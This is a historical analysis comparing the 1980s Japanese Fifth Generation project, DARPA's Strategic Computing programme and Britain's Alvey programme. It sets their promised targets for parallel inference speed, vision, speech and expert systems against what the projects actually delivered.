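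Keith Clark and Steve Gregory had designed a logic language that never went back, and so had Ehud Shapiro. Kazunori Ueda simplified their approach in a language called Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC), which became the basis of ICOT's parallel language, KL1. A rule in GHC can have a guard, which is a condition that comes before a vertical bar. These two rules find the larger of two numbers:

```
max(X, Y, Z) :- X >= Y | Z = X.
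max(X, Y, Z) :- X <  Y | Z = Y.
```

The computer runs them in three steps:

1. It checks the guards. If another processor is still working out X or Y, it waits.
2. As soon as one guard holds, it commits to that rule and discards the other. This is "committed choice".
3. It carries out the part after the bar, which gives Z its value. Nothing that happens later can take the value back.

Because values are final, any processor that needs Z can use it immediately, and hundreds of processors can work on different parts of a program. The programmer does not have to write separate instructions to make the processors wait for each other. The waiting rule also built dataflow into the language. This gave ICOT the combination of dataflow and logic that JIPDEC had lacked in 1981, and it worked on fairly conventional processors.

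In exchange, KL1 gave up automatic search. If a KL1 program commits to silver and silver turns out not to be cheap, the program fails without trying copper, so a failure does not mean that the facts contain no answer. KL1 also handles open questions badly. Prolog could use the two lines about copper in the first section to answer what conducts electricity. A direct KL1 version would wait for someone to name a material, because a guard can test a value but cannot supply one to the caller.

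Joseph Goguen of Oxford, reporting on ICOT's 1988 conference in the Office of Naval Research's *Scientific Information Bulletin* (1989), called GHC elegant but thought its meaning had little to do with logic. In *Parallel Basic Software* (1994), Chikayama conceded that without automatic search KL1 was a lower-level language than Prolog. Furukawa nevertheless considered GHC the most important achievement behind the project's success, because it let one group design hardware for KL1 while another wrote software in it. GHC was a sensible choice for building a parallel computer, but it gave up part of what had made logic programming attractive for reasoning with knowledge.

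### The Multi-PSI

ICOT exhibited a Multi-PSI at the 1988 conference with 64 PSI-II processors in a two-dimensional grid and a total of 5 gigabytes of memory. ICOT had originally scheduled a first parallel inference machine for late 1984, and JIPDEC had wanted a 100-processor machine by the end of the project's middle stage. Goguen found the work on computer design ordinary and behind schedule. The Multi-PSI had been running for only two weeks, so ICOT had no thorough measurements to show him.

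William Dally of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was impressed by the engineering but saw few new ideas. Nobody at ICOT could tell him how long it took to send a message between processors, but he got the impression that it took around 50 to 500 microseconds. At the PSI-II's rated speed, one inference took about 3 microseconds, so a processor could have made about 17 to 165 inferences in that time. A program split into very small pieces could easily lose more time on messages than it gained from the extra processors.

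Hermenegildo made a similar criticism in *Research on Parallel Logic Language Implementation and Architecture at ICOT*, after a two-week visit in the summer of 1988. He thought ICOT should spend less effort on speeding up single instructions and more on placing work close to its data. KL1 was simpler than Prolog, so he saw no good reason for it to run more slowly on most machines. He also found that ICOT tended to build before measuring, and that it had based some hardware decisions on simulations of perhaps a single test program.

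### Five models of the PIM

ICOT and its partner companies then built five PIM models to compare different designs. *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* gives their specifications:

| Model | Processors | Arrangement | Time per processor cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIM/p | 512 | 64 clusters of eight, linked as a hypercube | 60 nanoseconds (design figure) |
| PIM/m | 256 | Two-dimensional grid, compatible with the Multi-PSI | 65 nanoseconds |
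| PIM/c | 256 | 32 clusters of eight, linked by a central switch | 50 nanoseconds (design figure) |
| PIM/k | 16 | One cluster, for experiments with fast local memory | 100 nanoseconds |
| PIM/i | 16 | Two clusters of eight, for experiments within a cluster | 100 nanoseconds (design figure) |

The clusters were meant to reduce the overhead of sending messages between processors. The eight processors in a PIM/p cluster shared one memory, so they could exchange data without using the network. Fetching data from another cluster was much slower. Hermenegildo had warned at the design stage that it might take 500 times as long as fetching it locally.

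The project aimed to build a prototype with 1,000 processors, and in 1988 Dally reported that ICOT still planned a single machine with 1,024. The largest PIM had 512. In *Achievements of the FGCS Project*, ICOT claimed "about 1,000 processors in total", which is accurate only if the five models' processors are added together, for a total of 1,056.

### Whether the machines reached 100 million LIPS

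ICOT measured the PIM in "reductions" per second, not LIPS. A reduction is one step in a KL1 program, in which the computer takes a goal, applies a rule and replaces the goal with smaller goals (Chikayama and Fujise, 1998). It is roughly equivalent to an inference in Prolog, but a KL1 processor has to check whether its data have arrived, while a Prolog processor may have to record untried alternatives. A problem that needs search can also take many extra steps in KL1, because the programmer has to write the search as part of the program.

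In its demonstration handout, *Parallel Inference System*, ICOT rated each processor of the PIM/p and PIM/m at 300,000 to 600,000 reductions a second on "append", a program that joins two lists. It rated a full PIM/p at about 250 million, or about 488,000 for each of its 512 processors. That is near the middle of the per-processor range, so ICOT seems to have multiplied the speed of one processor by 512. If so, the total would hold only if every processor stayed busy and never waited for another.

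Outside experts gave lower figures. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Tärnlund credited the PIM with about 100 million LIPS in 1992 but added that these "may not quite be the original LIPS". Stickel (1992), in *Report on ICOT*, also accepted that ICOT had reached 100 million, and Feigenbaum later gave 150 million. They may have been describing the PIM/m, which ICOT used for its demonstrations. At ICOT's rating, that machine's 256 processors would reach 77 million to 154 million reductions a second.

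Furukawa himself was more cautious. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reports his forecast that a future circuit board would run at 20 million LIPS, 100 times as fast as the PIM's. Each PIM processor filled one board, so the comparison implies about 200,000 LIPS per processor. At that speed, a PIM/p would just reach the target, at 102 million LIPS, and a PIM/m would reach only half of it. He expected a large machine to reach 1 billion LIPS, the top of the 1981 range, around 2000.

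The small number of instructions per step also helped. ICOT equated 250 million reductions with about 3.6 billion ordinary instructions, or 14 per reduction, while JIPDEC had assumed 100 to 1,000 per inference. At 100, the PIM/p's 3.6 billion instructions a second would have produced only 36 million inferences. Some of the saving came from special instructions and a better understanding of how to run logic programs, but append is also about as simple as a logic program can be.

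ICOT met the lower limit of its speed target, but only on an easy program and by counting KL1 steps. Few programs that people wanted to run would have come close to that speed.

### Comparison with ordinary workstations

In his own comparison, Van Roy used running times on five small programs instead of LIPS (logical inferences per second), because the work in one inference varies too much. In the table, the DEC mainframe compiler of 1977 scores 1, and higher scores mean faster execution.

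| Prolog system | Computer | List reversal | Average of five programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICOT's ESP | PSI-II | 41 | 16 |
| Quintus 2.0 | Sun 3/60 | 11 | 4 |
| SICStus 2.1 | SPARCstation 1+ | 39 | 17 |
| Aquarius | SPARCstation 1+ | 120 | 29 |
| Parma | MIPS R3230 | 330 | 140 |

The PSI-II was four times as fast as Quintus on a Sun workstation of about the same age, so special hardware brought an advantage in the mid-1980s. Van Roy's table does not include the PSI-III, but at two to three times the speed of the PSI-II, it would average about 32 to 48. That is still faster than SICStus, a widely used Prolog system, on a Sun SPARCstation. But by 1990, when the PSI-III first ran, the experimental Parma compiler averaged 140 on the MIPS R3000, a general-purpose processor. That is about three to four times the PSI-III's estimated average.

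The comparison matters for the parallel machines because the PIM/m also used the PSI-III as its processor. The DEC compiler took 53.7 milliseconds to reverse the 30-item list, or about 9,200 inferences a second. Parma was 330 times as fast, at about 3 million. A PIM processor ran 300,000 to 600,000 KL1 steps a second on the similar append program, a tenth to a fifth of Parma's rate. On paper, about 33 workstation processors running Parma would have reached 100 million LIPS.

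That total is as theoretical as ICOT's 250 million. Parma performed worse on large programs unless someone tuned them, and 33 separate workstations are not a parallel computer. *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines* (Kumon and Hatazawa, 1994) tested KLIC, a version of KL1 for ordinary Unix computers, and found that its speed on several processors depended entirely on the general-purpose software that carried the messages. The PIM's dedicated network was therefore more valuable than its processors.

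ICOT's own later tests support this. KLIC translates KL1 into C and uses none of the PIM's special features. When Chikayama and his colleagues ran it on a single PIM/p processor, it was on average about as fast as the KL1 implementation they had written specially for the machine. They had not expected this, and in 1992 Stickel had still believed that the special processors made KL1 faster. The comparison somewhat favoured KLIC, because the special implementation was also built to run in parallel. On Unix computers KLIC ran about twice as fast as SICStus Prolog, partly because it never had to backtrack, so Hermenegildo had been right that KL1 did not need to be slower than Prolog.

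### How the scope narrowed

In 1981 the project had numerical targets for translation, speech and pictures. By 1987 its stated aim for translation was less specific. In *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, ICOT's research director, Fuchi (1987), told a translation conference that the project offered "basic technologies" for future systems, including translation systems. This was a reasonable aim, but it did not commit ICOT to building a translator with 100,000 words.

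Language research continued on a smaller scale. ICOT wrote an experimental language-understanding program called DUALS, and Goguen admired its work on how a sentence's meaning depends on the situation. He also reported that a very large Japanese and English dictionary was under construction to support the project. Developers of a translation system could have used all of this, but none of it had to meet JIPDEC's limits on accuracy and cost.

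Accounts of the original goal changed over time. In 1993, Furukawa summarised the committee's proposals and described the goal as a set of hardware and software technologies and a prototype with 1,000 processors and the inference speed promised in 1981. He did not mention vocabularies, speakers or pictures. *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (Ueda, 2018) defines the technical goal as "Parallel Inference technologies".

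As early as 1988, Shunichi Uchida, who led the laboratory responsible for the PIM, told Jane Liu of the University of Illinois that the prototype would matter much less than the young engineers who trained at ICOT and went back to their companies.

### The 1992 demonstrations

ICOT presented its results at a conference in Tokyo in June 1992. By then its researchers had written parallel programs for theorem proving, legal reasoning, gene analysis and chip design. The programs ran under PIMOS, an operating system that ICOT had written entirely in KL1.

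The theorem prover, MGTP, produced the best evidence. It works forward from known facts to their consequences, and it was meant to make up for the search that KL1 lacked. *Automated Theorem-Proving Research In The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* (Stickel, 1993) reports that MGTP solved previously open problems in finite algebra. One took three hours on a PIM with 256 processors. Stickel estimated that one processor of the same power would have needed a month, or about 720 hours. That is a speed-up of roughly 240 times, although "a month" is a round figure.

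This was a success for parallel inference, because mathematicians had not known the answer and few people would have waited a month for it. Other programs may not have run as efficiently, since searches of this kind often divide into many cases that processors can check separately while sending few messages.

Legal reasoning and gene analysis can be divided in a similar way, since a program can compare a new case with many precedents at once, or a new gene sequence with many known ones. At the 1988 conference, Goguen saw a program match DNA sequences with impressive efficiency on the CHI-II, another of ICOT's single-processor machines, which had a very large memory. In 1992, Tärnlund singled out legal reasoning as one of the more interesting applications. Chip design is harder to divide, because moving one component can affect the wiring of many others.

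The demonstrations showed that programmers could write large and varied parallel programs in KL1, which had been uncertain in 1982, but not that the programs were useful outside the laboratory. According to Feigenbaum, all the applications remained demonstrations, and the Japanese computer makers became disenchanted because the project gave them nothing their customers found effective.

### The targets one by one

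| 1981 target for 1990 | ICOT's result by 1992 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | About 100 million to 150 million, in KL1 steps | Lower limit met about two years late |
| Personal logic machine with 100,000 to 1 million LIPS | 330,000 LIPS in 1986 | Met early |
| Parallel machine with at least 1,000 processors | 512 in the largest machine, 1,056 in all five | Missed |
| Knowledge base with 20,000 rules and 100 gigabytes of data | Kappa, a parallel database system | Not demonstrated at this size |
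| Question answering with 5,000 words and 10,000 rules | DUALS, an experimental program | Not demonstrated at this size |
| Translation with 100,000 words and 90 per cent accuracy | Research on language and meaning | Dropped |
| Typing from speech, spoken conversation and recognising speakers | No system | Dropped |
| Storing and retrieving 100,000 pictures | No system | Dropped |
| Playing Go at amateur 1 dan | No program anywhere played this well | Missed |

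The item in the first row missed the committee's date of 1990 but was on time, or nearly so, by ICOT's own schedule. MITI then extended the project by a year, to March 1993, so that ICOT could evaluate and improve the complete system.

Fuchi acknowledged that the project had fallen short of its original ambitions. In a June 1992 New York Times story reproduced by San José State University, he recalled that critics had once called the project reckless and said they now complained "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

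## How DARPA's demonstrations compared with the milestones

Strategic Computing did best in speech recognition, where Carnegie Mellon University reached the 1988 milestone early, and worst in vision. The Navy used part of the battle-management system, but the driverless vehicle and the fighter pilot's assistant never went into service. Roland and Shiman give the fullest account of the trials. They interviewed many of the people involved, but DARPA never gave them complete access to its files.

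### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

In August 1984 DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build the vehicle. It was an eight-wheeled fibreglass box, 14 feet long and 10 feet high, with a diesel engine, a camera at the front and racks of computers inside. The University of Maryland supplied the first road-following programs, and Martin Marietta tested them near Denver, Colorado.

| Date | Terrain and task | Distance and speed | Sensors and computers |
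|---|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Mostly straight paved road | 1,016 metres, averaging 3.5 km/h | Colour video camera; VICOM image processor and Intel single-board computers |
| November 1985 | Road with a sharp curve and a T-junction, then back again | Required: 10 km/h on the first straight, 3 km/h in the curve | Laser range finder added; ten processors in all |
| June 1986 | Test track | Not reported | Overhauled vision software |
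| Summer 1987 | Open country with gullies, bushes, rocks and steep slopes | Not reported | Digital map; planning software from Hughes |
| November 1987 | Road with plastic rubbish bins as obstacles | Top speed 20 km/h, average 14 km/h, up to 8 km/h around the bins | Warp parallel computer and Sun workstation added |

According to Roland and Shiman, the vehicle passed the November 1985 test, but they give only the speeds DARPA required and not those the vehicle reached. They add that it often behaved erratically that day.

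In May 1985 the rules let the vehicle drive without vision for up to a quarter of the course, but it used vision for 870 metres, or 86 per cent. It took about a second to travel each metre, close to walking pace, whereas the corridor robot on which DARPA had based its estimates had needed 15 minutes per metre. The vehicle managed this with ordinary commercial computers, probably because its task was easier. It only had to find the edges of a road.

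It followed the road in five steps:

1. The image processor combined the camera's red, green and blue pictures to make the road stand out.
2. A program traced the road's left and right edges.
3. It calculated the points midway between them and placed these on a three-dimensional grid, which the engineers called a "scene model".
4. A second program compared the new scene model with earlier ones. If it looked plausible, the program plotted a path along the centre of the road. If not, the program made up a substitute from stored data.
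5. A third program worked out the vehicle's position from a gyroscopic compass and distance counters, compared it with the path, and steered.

In May 1985 the vehicle produced 238 scene models, about one every 4.5 seconds, and moved about 4 metres between them. At 20 km/h it would have travelled 25 metres in that time, so its vision system needed to be much faster as well as more reliable.

Most of the trouble came in the second step. The program looked for a boundary between two colours or shades, but tree shadows and patches of fresh asphalt also create such boundaries. Heavy vehicles tracked dirt from the shoulder onto the tarmac, reducing the contrast the program needed to find the real edge. In autumn the low sun glittered on polished pebbles in the road surface. The system could find a road one day and fail to find the same road the next.

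In the third step, the program had to work out where the road went from a flat camera image, which required assumptions about the shape of the ground. Maryland tried four methods. The first worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes produced a road that folded back under itself. The second assumed flat ground and failed on hills. The third handled hills but not curves. The fourth solved the problem with curves but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. A faster computer would have helped with the fourth method, but it would not have enabled the program to identify which dark line was a shadow.

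Carnegie Mellon, which was developing its own vehicles for DARPA, had similar difficulties. Its vision systems had trouble detecting grey asphalt in a Pittsburgh park and sometimes misidentified tree trunks as roads because trunks have sharp, straight edges. The researchers resorted to marking the road with masking tape. In 1991 they still had no single vision program that worked on every kind of road.

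In the summer of 1987 the much-improved Denver vehicle drove cross-country on a route it had chosen from a digital map, steering round obstacles. Roland and Shiman describe this as a first for an autonomous vehicle. The run came closer to the military purpose than any of the road runs, but they do not report that the vehicle located itself by recognising landmarks, as the 1988 vision milestone required.

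The day after the November 1987 demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers visited the site. One of them, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon, praised Martin Marietta's work but called the programme "too much demo-driven". Kanade had a competing interest because his university was building a rival test vehicle, but DARPA took the panel's advice and dropped the remaining milestones. From March 1988 it offered the vehicle to researchers as a shared test bed. Few wanted to use it, and many preferred to take recorded images back to their own laboratories. The first phase had cost over $13 million, and the test bed alone would have cost another $3 million to $4 million a year. The Army had no requirement for a robot vehicle, and one officer complained that this one was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, and Martin Marietta stopped work that winter.

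### The Pilot's Associate

Two teams of contractors began building the Pilot's Associate in February 1986. DARPA awarded $13.2 million to a team led by Lockheed and $8.8 million to one led by McDonnell Aircraft. According to the Good Science Project, both companies also paid half the cost of development, because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter.

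In the first major trial, in March 1988, Lockheed's system flew a simulated mission. It detected a stuck fuel valve and dealt with it, revised the mission plan when circumstances changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. The computers took 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight, which was six times too slow for real-time use. The team was not running all of the software on the fastest machines available, and it expected parallel computers to close the gap by about 1990. McDonnell's team did poorly in the same round of trials.

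Lockheed's second trial, in November 1989, added reasoning from imperfect sensor data. By then the team had rewritten some programs in faster languages and moved some of the expert systems to faster computers. The five expert systems had different objectives and sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, so the team had also developed a chart of plans and goals that the system used to infer what the pilot was trying to do.

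The project then turned from research to producing something the Air Force could fly within about three years. Roland and Shiman report that DARPA ordered the change soon after the first trial, to the dismay of the Air Force scientists. The Good Science Project says the Air Force itself decided on the change because the trials had gone so well. Roland and Shiman's account is more convincing because it draws on Carl Lizza, who managed the project for the Air Force and thought the order had taken away the project's freedom to experiment and fail.

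To reach real-time speed, the engineers switched to a simpler and more conservative design. The system still could not recognise some manoeuvres by other aircraft or predict where they would lead. In 1991 Lizza and the project's chief engineer, Sheila Banks, wrote that the project had often needed technology that did not exist, including ways to reason about uncertainty and to model what a pilot was thinking. After the final demonstration in June 1992, officials declared the project an "unqualified success". Lizza considered it a failure and said the cockpit displays were "anything but intelligent or intuitive". No such system had entered service by the end of the decade.

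In its plan, DARPA had proposed comparing pilots in mock combat with and without the assistant. The accounts of these trials describe what the system did, but they do not show whether a pilot would have fought better with it.

### What the Pacific Fleet used

The naval project had an advantage over the other two because its developers worked beside the people who would use the system. DARPA and the Navy set up a test room at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor. The room received the same data as the operations staff, and officers tried each version of the system there and told the developers what to change.

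The headquarters system was to have five expert systems. The first, FRESH, kept track of which ships were ready for duty and helped decide where to send them. The developers installed a prototype in June 1986 and demonstrated it in August. Officers could question it in ordinary English through a program called IRUS, which had a vocabulary of about 5,000 words, including naval terms and proper names. The Good Science Project describes IRUS as speech recognition, but Roland and Shiman class it as language understanding, which fits its use in interpreting questions.

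By 1987 the fleet's staff routinely used FRESH to monitor their ships. It did in 90 minutes what had taken them about 15 hours. This is the best evidence that any of the three applications was useful, since the staff worked with real data and kept using the program. The tenfold time saving would mean more alongside a comparison of the quality of the decisions.

FRESH covered only a small part of what DARPA had promised. Work on the second expert system, which compared American and enemy strength, began in August 1987, nearly a year late. Work on the other three, which were to simulate campaigns, write operations plans and develop strategy, did not start until 1988. These three most resembled the adviser in DARPA's plan.

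A separate system for use at sea went aboard the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* in early 1986. After exercises in May, the Navy judged it useful and took an improved version on a six-month tour of the western Pacific, although it could not run in real time. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearances, and many did not want them, so they built the system with invented data and handed it over twice a year. The Navy added the real information and removed it before returning the program, so the developers never saw the knowledge their system was using.

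### Speech recognition, the strongest case

DARPA had given up on speech recognition in 1976 because it saw too little progress. The field recovered through statistical methods, in which researchers reduced spoken English to 48 sounds, plus silence, and used hidden Markov models to estimate how likely a stretch of recorded speech was to contain each one.

"Right" and "write" sound the same, so the programs told them apart using counts of which words tend to follow one another. "Turn right" is common and "turn write" hardly ever occurs, so after "turn" the programs chose "right". Speech researchers didn't have to ask an expert for a rule, and so avoided much of the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

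In January 1986 Carnegie Mellon demonstrated a system that recognised 250 words in continuous speech from any speaker. According to Roland and Shiman, by 1987 it could handle 1,000 words with 95 per cent accuracy, but processing took ten times as long as the speech itself. The Good Science Project says the university achieved over 90 per cent accuracy in real time that year. The two descriptions may refer to different versions of the system.

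The university's best-known system of the period was SPHINX, built by Kai-Fu Lee and his colleagues. They tested it on Resource Management, a set of recordings that DARPA provided to all its speech contractors. In it, people read aloud questions and commands about naval ships, using a vocabulary of 997 words, in quiet surroundings. SPHINX had not heard the test speakers before. Its accuracy depended heavily on how much help it got from a grammar, which limited the words that could come next:

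| Possible next words, on average | Words correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 | 96 per cent | 4 per cent |
| About 60 | 94 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Any of the 997 | 71 per cent | 29 per cent |

The 1988 speech milestone called for recognising sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary in low noise, with the system adapting to each speaker. SPHINX exceeded this requirement by working without adaptation. DARPA had set no error rate, but SPHINX's word error rate of 4 to 6 per cent, achieved with a grammar that limited which words could follow one another, was low enough to call the milestone met. Without the grammar, the rate was 29 per cent, so the result depended heavily on predictable sentences.

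### Demonstrations and controlled tests

Martin Marietta ran over 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, including 60 over the whole track. Such practice is normal engineering, but it meant that the programmers knew the road well. The vehicle's success there was therefore little evidence of how it would do on another road or in different weather.

In a controlled test, someone other than the developer chooses the material, the developer does not see it beforehand, and everyone counts errors the same way. Speech researchers compared the program's output with a correct transcript and added up the wrong, missing and extra words. If a speaker asks "where is the nearest carrier" and the program prints "where is nearest carrier now", it has left out "the" and added "now", which makes two errors in a five-word sentence, an error rate of 40 per cent.

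Once every laboratory used the same recordings, DARPA could compare methods directly and measure progress from one year to the next. It could not do this for the land vehicle. The vehicle made a run at 3.5 km/h in 1985 and one at 14 km/h in 1987, but the task, sensors and computers had also changed. A comparable test for vehicles might have used several unfamiliar roads and counted how often a person had to take over.

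The Resource Management test did not measure how well a system would cope with a fighter pilot under stress in a noisy cockpit. Texas Instruments built a 200-word system for cockpit use, and by 1987 pilots were trying it in F-16s. Its vocabulary matched the 1989 milestone, but Roland and Shiman report no error rate, so it is unclear whether the system worked well enough.

They conclude that speech and language understanding exceeded the plan's numerical targets, and that systems that could handle 10,000 words of natural speech from any speaker were running by the programme's end. Their evidence is weaker for language than for speech. One program, PROTEUS, could process naval reports about broken air compressors in 1986, a much narrower task than understanding streams of text on many subjects.

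### Expert systems and parallel machines

None of the applications received the general-purpose expert system that DARPA had planned. DARPA had paid two leading software companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to build tools for many kinds of problems, but the contractors on the military projects mostly had to write their own software.

Two encyclopedia articles by the expert-systems researcher Frederick Hayes-Roth show the retreat. In 1987 he described the programme's goal as at least 10,000 rules and a hundredfold gain in speed. Such a gain would raise the 1983 speed of 50 to 100 rules a second to between 5,000 and 10,000, not far below the 12,000 originally planned. But the goal for the number of rules had fallen to a third of the promised 30,000. In his 1992 revision, he gave no speed forecast and wrote that the field still lacked a theory of how to enlarge these systems while keeping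 them intelligible.

The parallel computers did better. The best known, Thinking Machines Corporation's Connection Machine, divided its work among about 64,000 simple processors. The second model appeared in April 1987 and by 1988 could sustain 2 billion to 10 billion arithmetic operations a second on large problems. DARPA placed at least sixteen of the machines with various organisations.

The Connection Machine passed DARPA's 1986 target for signal processing about two years late, but it was at least a hundred times too slow to meet the target for the end of the decade. Programmers also found such machines very hard to use for most purposes. The machines were still a real advance, and researchers had already begun using them for scientific arithmetic instead of AI.

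### The change of course after 1987

Budget cuts came before any change of policy. The Reagan administration asked Congress for $142 million for Strategic Computing in 1986, but cuts and money reserved for another project left about $104 million. Carnegie Mellon got one test vehicle instead of the five it had proposed, and some applications did not receive the expected parallel computers.

In late 1987 Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took charge of DARPA's computing office. He thought AI was possible but lacked the necessary ideas, and that extra money would not produce them. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon. His policy was to "wait for the wave", which meant putting DARPA's limited money into fields that were already making progress.

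Researchers at Carnegie Mellon gave him figures for three years of progress in speech, language and driving. He replied that he saw no new ideas. Robert Simpson, who helped manage DARPA's AI work, responded with a list of more than 80 AI systems in use or at the prototype stage, but failed to persuade him.

The office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Spending on expert systems dropped from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990. But Schwartz gave more money to speech recognition, which was developing its standard tests, and to Carnegie Mellon's test vehicle. He also started projects on neural networks, which the original programme had largely ignored.

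Schwartz thought parallel computing was the field to back, but he had little money to invest in it, and spending on new parallel machines stayed near $20 million a year. The shift was clearer in the programme's goals. Stephen Squires, who ran the parallel computing work, wanted general-purpose computers capable of a trillion operations a second by the early 1990s. In 1989 he drafted a plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing that demoted machine intelligence from its own layer to a part of "software". DARPA never released the plan. The agency published no annual report on Strategic Computing after 1988, and a government-wide initiative in high-performance computing replaced the programme in the early 1990s.

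Victor Reis, who became DARPA's director during this period, told an interviewer for DARPA (2007) that he soon decided computing was the most important thing the agency could work on. He mainly meant parallel machines and simulation. He found the Defense Department slow to adopt the machines, and he made more use of them after moving to the Department of Energy, which needed to simulate nuclear explosions after it stopped testing real ones.

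### Whether DART repaid the money

The strongest counterexample to this disappointing record is DART, a program that helped the armed forces plan the movement of troops and supplies during the Gulf War of 1990–91. It came out of automated-planning research by DARPA and the Air Force's Rome Laboratory. According to DARPA, DART alone repaid the agency's thirty years of investment in AI.

Sources differ on how much AI spending DART is said to have justified. The broadest claim covers all government spending on AI research over thirty years, and the source usually cited for it is a US Department of Commerce assessment of the AI industry dated August 1994. Roland and Shiman write only that DART "is said" to have justified the AI spending during Strategic Computing, which lasted a decade. They do not say who calculated this or how much DART saved.

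The smaller claim is at least arithmetically possible. *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift* reports that a typical mission to the Gulf cost $280,000 and that the Military Airlift Command had flown more than 25,000 by August 1991, for a total of about $7 billion. At 1987 and 1989 spending rates, ten years of AI and robotics in DARPA's computing office would have cost roughly $300 million to $470 million. DART could have covered this by saving 1,100 to 1,700 missions, or 4 to 7 per cent of the airlift.

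Whether DART repaid thirty years of funding depends on how many flights the planners would have wasted without it, which nobody could observe. The airlift command also had its own automated scheduling system, so DART was not responsible for all the efficient planning. Reis, who ran DARPA during the war, said in the 2007 interview that the agency's response to it was one of the things he was proudest of. His examples included infrared markers that identified friendly vehicles and a computer reconstruction of a tank battle, but not DART. The omission is weak evidence because he was recalling events from sixteen years earlier, but a program that had repaid thirty years of funding would have been an obvious example.

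DART was probably valuable, and like FRESH, it suggests that planning software could help the armed forces. The claim that it repaid decades of research is best treated as an official's estimate with no published calculation. DART does not make up for a missed milestone in vision or expert systems, because it did a different job.

### The American score

In this table, "partly met" covers results that were weaker than the milestone required or that lack an essential measurement, such as an error rate. "Abandoned" means DARPA gave up the goal before its deadline.

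| Target and year | Best result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Vision:** simple terrain with crude objects, 1986 | Followed a test road in 1985–86; avoided bins in November 1987 | Partly met |
| Match landmarks with a map, 1988 | Drove across country from a digital map in 1987 | Partly met |
| Landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain, 1990 | Vehicle cancelled in 1988 | Abandoned |
| Reconnaissance in changing surroundings, 1992 | Dropped from the 1987 plan | Abandoned |
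| **Land vehicle:** up to 10 km/h on roads, 1985 | Passed a test requiring 10 km/h | Met |
| 80 km/h on roads, 1990 | 20 km/h in 1987 | Abandoned |
| 10 km/h off the road, 1989 | Cross-country run in 1987, speed not reported | Abandoned |
| **Speech:** 100 separate words in severe noise, 1986 | 200-word cockpit system by 1987, no error rate | Partly met |
| 1,000-word sentences, 1988 | 95 per cent accuracy by 1987, from any speaker | Met early |
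| 200 words from any speaker in severe noise, 1989 | The same cockpit system | Partly met |
| 10,000 words with natural grammar, 1992 | Running by 1993, according to Roland and Shiman; no error rate | Partly met |
| **Language:** commands and database questions, 1986 | IRUS at Pearl Harbor, August 1986 | Met |
| Paragraph-length reports, 1988 | PROTEUS, on air-compressor failures | Partly met |
| Conversation about planning, 1990 | JANUS, a successor to IRUS for vague questions, 1987 | Partly met |
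| Streams of text and several users, 1993 | No system described at this level | Missed |
| **Expert systems:** 30,000 rules at 12,000 a second, 1993 | Goal reduced to 10,000 rules by 1987 | Abandoned |
| **Pilot's Associate** | Simulator demonstrations; never in service | Partly met |
| **Naval battle management** | FRESH in routine use by 1987; little of the promised strategic advice | Partly met |
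| **Signal processing:** 1 billion operations a second, 1986 | Connection Machine, 2 billion to 10 billion by 1988 | Met late |
| 1 trillion operations a second, end of the decade | The same machine, at least 100 times too slow | Missed |

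## What official reviewers in Britain and Japan concluded

Official reviewers in Britain and Japan mostly asked whether the research was good and whether companies and universities had learned to work together, rather than whether the projects had delivered the promised capabilities on time. They were generally positive about the research and the collaboration, but much less positive about whether industry could use the results.

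### Three reviews of Alvey

The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, published a review of Alvey's value for money in March 1988. By law, the office can examine how economically and effectively a department carries out a policy, but it cannot question the merits of the policy itself. It therefore could not rule on whether Britain should have spent less on chips and more on AI. At least three of the five large demonstrators were still unfinished when it reported.

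Erik Arnold, a consultant at Booz, Allen and Hamilton and a visiting fellow at Sussex University, evaluated only the IKBS programme. Arnold (1989) concluded that it had strengthened academic research in AI and had begun to build up the field in British companies, which were doing more research and more willing to try applications. He also found weaknesses in how the strategy was drawn up and carried out.

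According to *Contemporary Cybernetics* (1989), a journal column that summarised Arnold's full report, Britain had very few AI scientists when Japan announced its plans, and probably only one university department able to do the work. Keliher later counted 96 IKBS projects with academic partners. Even if "one department" was too low, the field had clearly grown. But the number of projects doesn't show what the resulting programs could do, and willingness to experiment is a modest result for industry.

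The most thorough review was *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (Guy and colleagues, 1991), which ran to more than 200 pages. The industry department and the research council, two of Alvey's three sponsors, commissioned it from outside experts led by Ken Guy and Luke Georghiou. The two had followed the projects while they were still running, an approach they described in *Real-time evaluation and the management of mission-oriented research* (Guy and Georghiou, 1989), a paper for the United Nations. Evaluators who start early can question people before hindsight changes their accounts, but they may still have to wait years for products.

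The team also used "co-nomination analysis" to study research networks. Evaluators ask researchers to name others whose work is relevant to their own, then draw a link between any two people named by the same researcher. Together, these links show which groups are connected and which are isolated.

The evaluators counted more than 300 Alvey projects, almost 200 of which had both industrial and academic teams. Guy and colleagues thought the programme had been particularly successful at bringing these teams together and had greatly strengthened British research in information technology. Companies learned from the academics, but academics had less success in gaining industrial expertise. Companies also did not share much know-how with one another, even though ministers had chosen pre-competitive research so that rival companies could share it.

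Collaboration also caused problems. The government paid nothing until every partner had signed an agreement on who would own the results, and negotiating these agreements delayed many projects considerably. Once a project was under way, a company could change its direction only with the consent of the other partners and the government. If a company withdrew because its business had changed, its partners had to deal with the consequences. For small firms and small projects, the overheads sometimes outweighed the benefits.

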